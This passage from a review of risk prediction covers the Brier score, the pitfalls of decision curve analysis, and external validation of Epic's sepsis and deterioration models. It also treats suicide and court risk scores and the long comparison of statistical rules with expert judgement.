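Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, think a hospital should consider recalibrating a model whenever the correction could add meaningful benefit, even if the model already beats both defaults. They call the missed benefit a harm too, although other researchers have reserved "clinically harmful" for miscalibration that makes a model worse than a default. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, warn against correcting models automatically and want analysts to consider what caused the miscalibration. For example, if a model seems to overestimate risk only because the hospital fails to record some outcomes, recalibration would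 make its correct predictions wrong.

### The Brier score as an average over all thresholds

Many studies summarise a predictor with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* explains that only the true probabilities minimise the expected score, so it rewards both good ranking and calibration.

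The Brier score is also a sum of decision losses. Suppose a missed case costs 1 − *t* and a needless action costs *t*, which is the ratio of costs that makes *t* the right threshold. With *FN* for missed cases and *FP* for false positives,

Brier score = 2 × ∫ [(1 − *t*) × *FN*(*t*)/*n* + *t* × *FP*(*t*)/*n*] d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to 1.

For example, a person with a predicted risk of 20% who does not have the outcome is a false positive at every threshold up to 20%. Adding up the losses at those thresholds gives 0.04, which is 0.2 squared. The difference between two predictors' Brier scores is thus twice the area between their decision curves, with each threshold *t* weighted by 1 − *t*.

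This average includes thresholds that nobody would use. In the running example, predicting 18.2% for flagged people and 6.0% for the rest, instead of the base rate of 10% for everyone, improves the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0867. All of this improvement comes from thresholds between 6.0% and 18.2%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% or 20% would make the same decisions with either set of predictions, despite the difference in Brier score.

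The Brier score can also favour the worse option. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of cancer that may have spread to nearby lymph nodes. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is a relatively mild operation, so the threshold for removing them should be low. In the example, 20% of patients have the outcome. The paper compares two tests that each have an AUC of 0.725. One has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the other has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 50%. The table also includes two miscalibrated versions of a model with an AUC of 0.75.

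| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 0.8000 | 0.1579 |
| Test with few false positives | 0.1169 | 0.0979 |
| Test with high sensitivity | 0.1386 | 0.1689 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.1540 | 0.1483 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.1708 | 0.1583 |

The test with few false positives has the best Brier score but the lowest net benefit. Of the two models, the one that underestimates risk has the better Brier score, even though using it is worse than operating on everyone.

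*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes, as a partial remedy, a version of the Brier score that averages losses only over a plausible range of thresholds. This resolves the complaint about irrelevant thresholds if someone can specify that range.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the curve

Kerr and colleagues explain that analysts cannot use a decision curve to find the best threshold. An analyst can draw the curve from predicted risks and outcomes alone, and those data don't show how much the action helps or harms anyone, so choosing a threshold requires information from outside the data.

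One version of the mistake is to choose the threshold where net benefit is highest. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) noted that its model's net benefit was highest at low thresholds and suggested that the model might be especially valuable for finding patients early. But at a threshold near zero, false positives are given almost no weight, and net benefit is close to the base rate for almost any model, including a useless one that flags everybody.

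Another misreading is to look for the threshold where the gap between the model and the defaults is widest. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports an optimum at a threshold of about 50% and infers that the model offers the greatest clinical advantage there. The gap over the better default tends to be widest near the base rate, so its position depends more on how common the disease is in the sample than on when a doctor should act.

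*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* defines the reasonable range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's curve crosses those of the defaults, so a model could hardly fail at a reasonable threshold. *Development and validation of a predictive model for severe radiation-induced esophagitis* chooses a threshold of about 13% because it maximises sensitivity plus specificity, a rule that leaves out what the doctor would do next.

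Other papers report only that the model performed better. For example, the decision-curve results in *A multicenter, clinically interpretable prediction model for malignancy risk* describe "superior net benefit" for a thyroid model without naming a threshold or an action. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* lists failure to specify the clinical decision first. A 2019 review of 50 published analyses, however, found that 81% clearly stated the decision and almost all interpreted the curve correctly. It also found that 54% had not chosen an appropriate range of thresholds.

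These are faults in how researchers use the method, and stating the action and the range before drawing the curve would prevent most of them. In some fields, researchers rarely draw the curve at all. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in heart surgery, found that decision-curve analysis was still the exception. Researchers who had compared machine learning with the established score in a large national database judged the gain in net benefit to be modest.

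### One curve for different groups

Vickers and colleagues use the range of thresholds to represent differences between patients, such as how much they dislike medical procedures. Kerr and colleagues accept the range as a way to handle disagreement about a single policy. They object to reading different points on the curve as results for different kinds of patient, because every point is calculated from the whole population and patients with different thresholds may also have different risks.

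In one example, two models have nearly identical decision curves for a population made up of two groups of patients, one with a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. The second model's curve for the whole population shows a net benefit of 0.196 at 40% and 0.134 at 60%, but separate curves show that its true net benefit is 0.143 in the 40% group and 0.191 in the 60% group. The first model achieves 0.202 and 0.140 in these groups. The best policy is therefore to use the first model for the 40% group and the second for the 60% group, which the combined curves would not reveal.

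The proposed remedy is to draw a separate curve for each group that has its own threshold. This works for a few large groups, such as older and younger surgical patients, but not for individuals, because net benefit is calculated for a policy applied to many people.

### Sampling error and Bayesian curves

A curve drawn from a few hundred cases could look quite different in another sample. A curve is most likely to mislead when researchers test a model on the data they used to build it, because the model will have fitted some of the noise. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) found in simulations that the best correction was repeated tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly builds the model on nine-tenths of the data and tests it on the rest. In the 2019 review, 61% of the papers that tested a model on its own data and corrected for this problem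 did not make clear whether they had also corrected the decision curve.

Missing follow-up can also bias the result. If sicker patients are more likely to drop out of a study, the standard methods may miscount true and false positives. *Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reduces this bias by giving more weight to the remaining patients who resemble those who left.

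Statisticians disagree about what to do with the random error that remains. Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence intervals should not normally affect the choice of strategy. Someone hurrying to an appointment who can take either of two buses should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference is not statistically significant, because they have to take one of them.

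Requiring statistical significance would also demand very large studies. In a hypothetical test, a prostate model is applied to 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade cancer. The model has an AUC of 0.76 and is almost perfectly calibrated. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone, a gain equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men. The 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result, and at a threshold of 5% even 250,000 men would probably not be enough.

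The argument from the buses is weaker when one option is to keep an established practice. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, point out that replacing standard care too early can impose costs that a hospital cannot recover, so a cautious decision-maker may reasonably want stronger evidence before changing it. Their method allows for both attitudes. It starts from prior assumptions about the base rate, sensitivity and specificity, updates them with the observed cases, and draws many plausible decision curves. The probability that the model is useful at a given threshold is the share of those curves in which it beats both defaults at that threshold.

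For the hypothetical prostate model, the result at the 10% threshold implies a probability of about 97% that using the model is better than biopsying everyone, if the analyst starts with no opinion about the difference. That probability is much more informative than "not significant". A decision-maker who cares only about the expected result would adopt the model whenever the expected gain was positive, whatever the probability, while a cautious one might require a probability of at least 90%.

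The prior assumptions matter most where data are scarce. Cruz and Korthauer tested a heart attack model on 500 patients, 36 of whom had the outcome. At thresholds near the highest predicted risk, the conventional curve and its interval shrank to zero because the model flagged almost nobody. The Bayesian curve showed probable harm at high thresholds, but with so few flagged patients, that result came largely from the default prior, which treats all values of sensitivity and specificity as equally likely.

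### One figure for a range of decisions

Doctors often use one score for several purposes. A patient's risk of heart disease may influence what advice they get about exercise, how often they have check-ups and whether they are prescribed statins, each with its own threshold. Some researchers have tried to summarise a model's performance across a range of thresholds by averaging the height of its decision curve.

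*The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) points out that averaging net benefit across thresholds implicitly assumes a true positive is worth the same at each one, because net benefit is measured in true positives. In the paper's example, treatment makes little difference either way for patients with a threshold of 10%, but is a matter of life and death for those with a threshold of 11%. A simple average would count the two groups equally.

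Their alternative is

continuous net benefit = ∫ *ω*(*t*) × [*TP*(*t*)/*t* − *FP*(*t*)/(1 − *t*)] d*t*,

where *TP* and *FP* are now shares of all cases. The weight *ω* is 1/(1/*b* + 1/*h*), with *b* for the benefit of acting on a true case and *h* for the harm of acting needlessly. It is large only when both are large, so decisions with little at stake count for little. Choosing *ω* = *t*(1 − *t*) ranks models in the same order as the Brier score. That weight is greatest at a threshold of 50%, well above the thresholds at which most medical decisions take place.

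Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on data from the Framingham Heart Study, an American study of heart disease. For lifestyle advice and monitoring, they gave the most weight to thresholds just below 10%. A full model scored 8.3 true positives per 100 people, while a model with fewer inputs and a rule based on four risk markers each scored 7.3. The full model's score fell to 8.2 if doctors saw only whether it put a patient at high or low risk. Giving equal weight to all thresholds from 5% to 10% produced the same ranking. For statins, they used a single threshold of 10%, and the full model again came first.

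The new measure therefore would not have changed the choice of model in this example, as its developers acknowledge. It may matter more when decision curves cross. But a weak predictor that helps at one end of a range of thresholds and does harm at the other could still have a respectable average, so the curve remains necessary. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend reporting both the curve and the average, and advise against using the average if nobody can justify its weights.

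### From net benefit to better outcomes

A decision curve calculates what would have happened if people had followed the score. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do so, since an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. The calculation also assumes that the action has value. As Kerr and colleagues explain, it assumes that everyone who would have the outcome gains equally from the action, whatever their predicted risk. The data behind a curve cannot test this assumption, because they need not include anybody who received the action.

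For these reasons, Vickers and colleagues suggest that decision curves should sometimes be accompanied by impact studies, which measure how using a model affects decisions and patients. For example, the Dutch trial of the nausea model found that showing physicians the predicted risks left patients no better off, which no analysis of past cases could have established in advance.

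## Validation studies: how accurate the tools in use are

Validation studies show how well a tool ranks people on new data. They also report the risks among flagged and unflagged cases, which determine the range of thresholds at which the tool could help.

### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, an American medical-records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and co-authors reported an AUC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 6.6% of which involved sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the alert's sensitivity in that test as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%.

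In 1,000 such stays, the alert would go off in about 181, of which 22 would involve sepsis, and it would miss another 44 cases. The risk of sepsis is about 12% in flagged stays and 5.4% in unflagged ones, so the alert could help staff whose threshold for acting lies between those figures. A hospital that considers a quick bedside check worthwhile at a risk of 3% should check everyone. A hospital that requires a risk of 20% before starting strong antibiotics should not start them on the basis of the alert alone.

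The first version of Epic's sepsis model may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). By the time a doctor orders antibiotics, somebody already suspects an infection. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

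Wong and colleagues studied the second version in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital and emergency visits. At each site, they assessed it at the cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity. The last row of the table is calculated from their other figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate among visits analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
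| Cut-off (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Risk of unflagged patients | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

At the same four sites, the first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The second version is clearly better, with AUCs above the range for a weak predictor. In Oregon, its alert could be useful to anyone with a threshold between about 3% and 26%.

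These figures, however, overstate the model's performance. The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An alert that catches 60% of the remaining 70% gives advance warning of only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

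The table also treats each visit as a single prediction, but the model scores every patient every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to an alert when it appears. When predictions were judged by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUCs were 0.75 to 0.85, and staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where the model ran without showing staff its scores. The AUC was 0.86 when measured per stay and 0.62 when measured per prediction, with sepsis having to appear within eight hours of the prediction. There were 6 false alerts for every true one per stay and 24 per prediction. The study tested the general version of the model, and retraining it on local patients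 might have narrowed the gap.

Part of the difference comes from which scores the per-stay method compared. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms didn't count. For everyone else, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those patients stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

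Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

An overall AUC also depends on how many easy cases the sample contains. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the second version silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospital system. The AUC was 0.89, but two-thirds of the visits were by patients sent home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75. That figure is more relevant to a ward doctor, who has to choose between admitted patients.

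At a cut-off that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model had a sensitivity of 82% and a positive predictive value of 11.4% across all visits. The risk among unflagged patients was about 0.7%. An alert from this model might reasonably prompt a nurse to look at the patient again, but it would seldom justify treatment without further evidence.

### Deterioration scores

Epic's other tools have also tended to do worse in outside tests than in the company's own. Patel and colleagues pooled the results of 22 studies covering over 2.3 million patients.

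| Outcome predicted | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Some of the gap arises because outside researchers chose narrower groups of patients, who resemble each other more and so are harder to rank. The readmission model's worst result, an AUC of 0.51, came from 467 patients who were all receiving antibiotics by drip or injection after leaving hospital.

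Epic's deterioration index had the best validation results, but similar tools differ considerably in accuracy. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The best model, eCART, had an AUC of 0.895 for predicting this within 24 hours. Epic's index had an AUC of 0.808, below the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which nurses can add up without a computer.

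At cut-offs that caught about half of deteriorations, 17.3% of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 6.3% for Epic's index. The risk of deterioration after a reading that triggered no alert was about 0.5% for both. At these cut-offs, a doctor who would review a patient at a 3% risk could use either score, but one who would wait for a 10% risk could use only eCART. At a higher cut-off, the first alert came a median of one hour before deterioration with Epic's index and 11 hours before with eCART.

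A model with a higher AUC may still change very few decisions. *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a study of 15 Danish hospitals, compared NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history. In over two million admissions, the AUC for predicting death within 24 hours was 0.932 for the model and 0.902 for NEWS. Across the thresholds examined, the model's net benefit exceeded that of NEWS by at most 1.8 true positives per 10,000 patients.

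*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in the published version of the study, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the model added at most 1.9 true positives per 10,000 patients overall. Among patients with a NEWS score of 4 or less, it added at most 0.9 per 10,000, or one in about 11,000. Among those with a score of 7 or more, it added up to 78.1 per 10,000, or one in 128.

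The threshold condition probably explains this. Hardly any patients with normal vital signs have a risk of death near a threshold at which doctors would act, so a better estimate rarely changes their care. Many patients who are already unstable are near such a threshold, and the extra information can determine what doctors do. The data are retrospective, so a hospital that ran the complex model only for its high-risk patients might gain less in practice.

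### Suicide, self-harm and low base rates

Suicide prediction is the clearest example of how a model can have a respectable AUC even though its flags are nearly always wrong. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the models for suicide had an AUC of 0.69, a sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value was 6%. For self-harm treated in hospital, the models had an AUC of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 46%. With a base rate of 2.1%, the positive predictive value was 17%.

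When the outcome is rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a flag's positive predictive value is roughly its likelihood ratio times the base rate. The flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the best pooled results for suicide and self-harm are close to 10. Multiplying a very small risk by ten still gives a small risk. The table uses one-year base rates collected by Spittal and colleagues.

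| Outcome and group | Base rate | Positive predictive value, likelihood ratio 2 | Positive predictive value, likelihood ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 3.9% | 16.9% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 12.2% | 41.0% |
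| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 27.6% | 65.6% |

In a general population of one million, about 100 people would die by suicide in a year. A tool with the pooled sensitivity and false-positive rate would flag 45 of them, along with about 50,000 other people.

The base rate also depends on the period the prediction covers. Clinicians most want to know about the first days and weeks after a patient leaves a psychiatric hospital. Over four weeks, the base rate of self-harm is 2.1% instead of 6.5%, so the positive predictive value at a likelihood ratio of 10 falls from 41% to about 18%.

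This problem is hard to see in figures from case-control studies, because researchers choose how many people with and without the outcome to include, and often take equal numbers. The pooled case-control models for self-harm had a sensitivity of 82% and a false-positive rate of 9%. If half the people in a sample have the outcome, so do 90% of those flagged by such a model, compared with only 16% at the real base rate of 2.1%. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it was also higher in the case-control studies (0.93) than in the studies that followed people over time (0.80). Spittal and colleagues note that the case-control design is known to overestimate accuracy.

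They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets priority for treatment, and no better than older questionnaires. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm should have their needs assessed and receive treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, along with aftercare of proven value. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also advises against using prediction models to estimate the risk of repeated self-harm, and NHS England has restated that advice.

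Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are less pessimistic. They point out that NICE's evidence review included only two studies, and that without a model, services still ration care by clinicians' subjective judgement. They found 167 models, but only 14 had been tested on outside data. The median AUC in the outside tests was 0.81, and they judged that five models predicted well. But only 9 of the 29 outside tests checked calibration, and all but two were at high risk of bias. Developers of 41 models had artificially altered the balance of cases in their training data, which inflates predicted risks, and they recalibrated only one of those models afterwards.

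The two reviews disagree more about how a flag should be used than about how accurate it is. Based on the pooled figures for suicide, the risk is 6% for flagged people and about 0.4% for unflagged people. If an extra phone call is worthwhile at a 3% risk, such a flag could justify offering one. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective in some circumstances. The flag could not justify admitting somebody to hospital against their will, because 94 in 100 flagged people would not have died by suicide.

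Using the flag to withhold care is harder to defend. More than half of the people who die by suicide are in the unflagged group, and a service that offers therapy only to flagged patients turns them away. If a treatment is safe and useful enough to offer at a risk of 0.4%, the service should offer it to everyone. The guidance is therefore sound for the ordinary care of people who have harmed themselves, but it leaves open whether a score could help allocate a scarce additional service.

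### Risk scores in the courts

American courts use risk scores when they decide whether to release defendants before trial, what sentence to impose and whether to grant parole. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, bring together the main reviews of how accurate the tools are. Desmarais and co-authors reviewed six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Fazel and co-authors reviewed nine tools used in sentencing and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged only from 0.57 to 0.75, so much of the wider spread was probably due to chance. In an older meta-analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries, the average AUCs were 0.66 for any offence, 0.72 for violent offences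 and 0.74 for sexual offences.

These are weak predictors. Suppose that 20% of released defendants would be arrested again, and that a court flags the highest-scoring fifth. If the scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.70, about 39% of flagged defendants would be arrested again, compared with 15% of the others. The flag could help with decisions that have a risk threshold between 15% and 39%, which might include whether to provide supervision or help with getting to court. It could not help a judge who would detain only people more likely than not to be arrested again.

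A judge would need to know those percentages, but an AUC doesn't supply them. Calibration studies would, but very few validation studies include them, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite the sentencing review. So there is fair evidence that these tools rank defendants better than chance, but little about whether their stated probabilities are right.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers testing a pretrial score know the outcome only for defendants a judge released, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or be arrested on the street. The judge may have relied on the score or on facts the score leaves out.

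This can make a tool look better or worse than it is. In the running example, 60 of the 330 flagged people and 40 of the 670 unflagged people would be rearrested if released. Suppose judges release everyone unflagged but detain 130 of the flagged defendants. If the judges are good at spotting danger, those 130 might include 40 of the 60 who would have been rearrested. Only 20 of the 200 flagged people who were released are then rearrested, or 10%, when the true figure for the whole flagged group is 18.2%. The AUC among released defendants is 0.56 instead of 0.65.

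If the judges are poor at it, the 130 might include only 5 of the 60. The rearrest rate among released flagged defendants is then 27.5%, and the tool looks better than it is. Data on released defendants cannot show which of these happened, however large the sample, because the outcomes that would settle it are missing.

Treatment hides outcomes in a similar way. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient who then recovers, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records, so more effective treatment makes the alert seem less accurate. Testing a model without showing doctors its alerts removes the effect of the alerts themselves, but doctors still treat the patients they recognise as ill. The Danish team tried to correct for this by weighting patients according to how likely they were to receive an intervention. Such a correction can use only what hospitals record, and doctors may base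 their decisions on information that nobody wrote down.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested or convicted. Suppose that 20% of released people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and that the police catch half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%. If a score rated people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, a validation study that used arrests as its outcome would find the score perfectly calibrated, even though people in both neighbourhoods were equally likely to reoffend.

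Sepsis has no single agreed test, so researchers identify it from records, and the definition they choose affects how accurate a model appears. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the same model had an AUC of 0.85 with the definition US public health officials use for surveillance and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's hospital quality rules.

A definition of sepsis may also depend on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having a suspected infection only if somebody ordered a culture and gave them antibiotics, so their definition leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can also help create the diagnosis that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this affected their results much, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model replaced the old one.

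They also tested whether doctors could learn anything new from the model's scores. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But in their Boston study, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order.

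Accuracy is least meaningful when a model's inputs are part of the definition of the outcome it predicts. Ristori, Ruffini and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis*, built a model of septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, from the records of 477 patients at one hospital. Its AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.734 when they removed the severity scores and the measurements that doctors use to define shock, because the full model had mostly been recognising shock that was already present.

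### Moving a tool to a new place

One good validation study doesn't establish how well a tool will work elsewhere. Lyons and co-authors studied the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals. In the results that Patel and colleagues obtained from that study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and the two lowest figures came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common. Edelson and colleagues found that the AUC of Epic's deterioration index ranged from 0.73 to 0.86 across hospitals even within the Yale New Haven system.

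A cut-off may transfer between hospitals even less well than a ranking. The second Epic sepsis model reached 60% sensitivity at a cut-off of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, its staff would have received fewer alerts and missed more cases, and they could not have predicted this from Emory's results.

Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test a tool on their own patients before using it. This is more important outside the United States. Of the 29 external tests of suicide and self-harm models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues found, 26 used American data, and research on court tools is also overwhelmingly American. A European hospital or court that adopts one of these tools may have no published accuracy figure that applies to its own population.

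## Comparisons with base rates, simple rules and human judgement

A tool with an AUC of 0.65 may improve decisions or make them worse, depending on how people decided before they had it. Hospitals and courts without a statistical tool usually rely on a professional's judgement, which can also be a weak predictor. Researchers have compared professionals with statistical rules for almost a century, and the professionals have seldom been more accurate.

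### Experts against statistical rules

In a study published in 1928, the sociologist Burgess tried to predict which of 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons would succeed on parole. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

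In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only a student's school record and aptitude test score. The counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women, and less accurate for men.

By 1954, when Meehl reviewed the subject in a book, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts, and the statistical method had done at least as well in all of them. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies, on subjects that included medical diagnosis, parole, bankruptcy and success in training. They counted one method as better only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. The statistical method was better in 64 studies, the two were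 about equal in another 64, and the experts were better in 8. Those 8 studies had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference to their accuracy. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of statistical prediction at about 10%.

In most of these studies the experts had all the information the rule used and more, so the comparison favoured them. When a rule costs less than an expert's time, equal performance is also a reason to use the rule. But a rule can outperform an expert and still be too weak to change a decision.

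In Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, interviewers rated prisoners' prospects before the parole board decided 743 cases. The board granted parole in 85% of them, and about a quarter of the people released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of these failures. A model with three inputs (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22.

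The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers. The board followed their recommendation in all but one case, so the prisoners who most worried them probably stayed in prison, where nobody could check the predictions about them. Still, a correlation of 0.06 is very close to guessing.

The model was weak too. Its correlation of 0.22 explains about 5% of the variance and, if the scores follow bell curves, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64. On the same assumption, only about 1.5% of parolees would have a risk of failure above 50%, so a board that refuses parole only when failure is more likely than not would release almost everybody, with or without the model. The model would be more useful for deciding which parolees to supervise most closely, because the threshold for that decision may be near the base rate of 25%.

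### Why equal weights do well

Burgess gave every fact the same weight, although some presumably matter more than others. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that equal weights can still predict well. An admissions committee's original opinions of 111 University of Oregon graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with their professors' later ratings. A regression based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students whose data had not been used to set its weights. Adding the same three inputs with equal weights reached 0.48.

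The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the students, because its rating scale changed from year to year. But Dawes and his colleague Corrigan found a similar pattern elsewhere. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of their comparisons.

| | Experts or judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
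| Neurosis or psychosis (clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois students as judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon students as judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors (admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A "model of the judge" is a regression fitted to a person's judgements and then used in place of that person. Such models did better than the people they were fitted to, and the usual explanation is that they applied the same policy more consistently. But models with random weights did at least about as well, as long as each weight had the right sign. So the judges seem to have known whether each input should raise or lower the prediction, but little about how much weight to give it.

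A short calculation shows why this is often enough. Suppose *M* inputs are standardised, which means that each is measured in standard deviations from its own average. If input *i* has a correlation of *r*<sub>i</sub> with the outcome, and the average correlation between the inputs is *c*, the correlation between their equally weighted sum and the outcome is

Σ*r*<sub>i</sub> / √(*M* + *M*(*M* − 1)*c*).

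If three standardized inputs each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome and with each other, their sum has a correlation of 0.6/√4.2, or 0.29, with the outcome. Each input's own errors partly cancel in the sum, while whatever the inputs have in common with the outcome adds up.

Better weights would improve on this only slightly. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have correlations of 0.30 and 0.15 with the outcome, the best formula gives the first twice the weight of the second.

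| Weights | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Best (2 and 1) | 0.34 |
| Equal (1 and 1) | 0.32 |
| Wrong way round (1 and 2) | 0.27 |
| Equal, but with the second input reversed (1 and −1) | 0.11 |

With equal weights, the correlation is about 5% below the best possible. It is 20% below if the weaker input gets double weight, and more than two-thirds below if that input's direction is wrong.

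An analyst with few cases can't reliably find the best weights. With 50 cases, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.14, almost as large as the gap between 0.30 and 0.15, so the weaker input could easily look stronger in the sample. Dawes suggests that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per input before it does better than equal weights on new data. The table of real studies roughly fits this. The regression did better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients for 11 inputs, and slightly worse in the studies of grades, which had 90 students for 10 inputs.

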